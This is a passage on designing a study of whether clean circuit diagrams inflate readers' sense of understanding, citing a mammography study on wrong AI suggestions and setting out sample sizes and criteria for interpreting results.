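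*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a smaller medical study of this kind. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell less among very experienced radiologists (from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent) than among inexperienced ones (from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent).

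Twenty-seven people were enough because the effect was very large. With 27 circuit specialists and ρ at 0.5, researchers could reliably detect only differences above about half a standard deviation, so a null result would not show that the diagrams cause no overestimate. A significant result for novices and a non-significant one for specialists would not show that the two groups differ, either. A direct test of whether the diagram's effect differs between the groups by 0.3 standard deviations would need about 350 people in each cell if everyone saw only one form. It makes more sense to analyse specialists separately and report how uncertain the estimate is.

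### Which results would count

The worry would be justified for these readers and circuits if, compared with the text, the clean diagram raised readers' ratings of their own understanding more than it raised their scores. The evidence would be stronger if the random diagram raised ratings about as much.

To refute the worry, researchers would need to rule out an increase in the calibration gap of 0.3 standard deviations, which a non-significant difference alone does not do. With 175 people per group, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 0.21 standard deviations either way. If the clean diagram and the text produced the same gap, the interval would run from −0.21 to +0.21 and rule out an increase of that size. A clean diagram that narrowed the gap, or raised scores and ratings together, would count even more clearly against the worry. An estimated increase of 0.15 would be inconclusive,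 because its interval, from −0.06 to +0.36, would include both zero and 0.3.

The diagram with gaps would succeed if it lowered ratings while scores stayed the same or rose. If both fell, the extra marks would probably just have made the figure harder to use. Researchers should write down these interpretations, and the smallest difference they care about, before recruiting participants.
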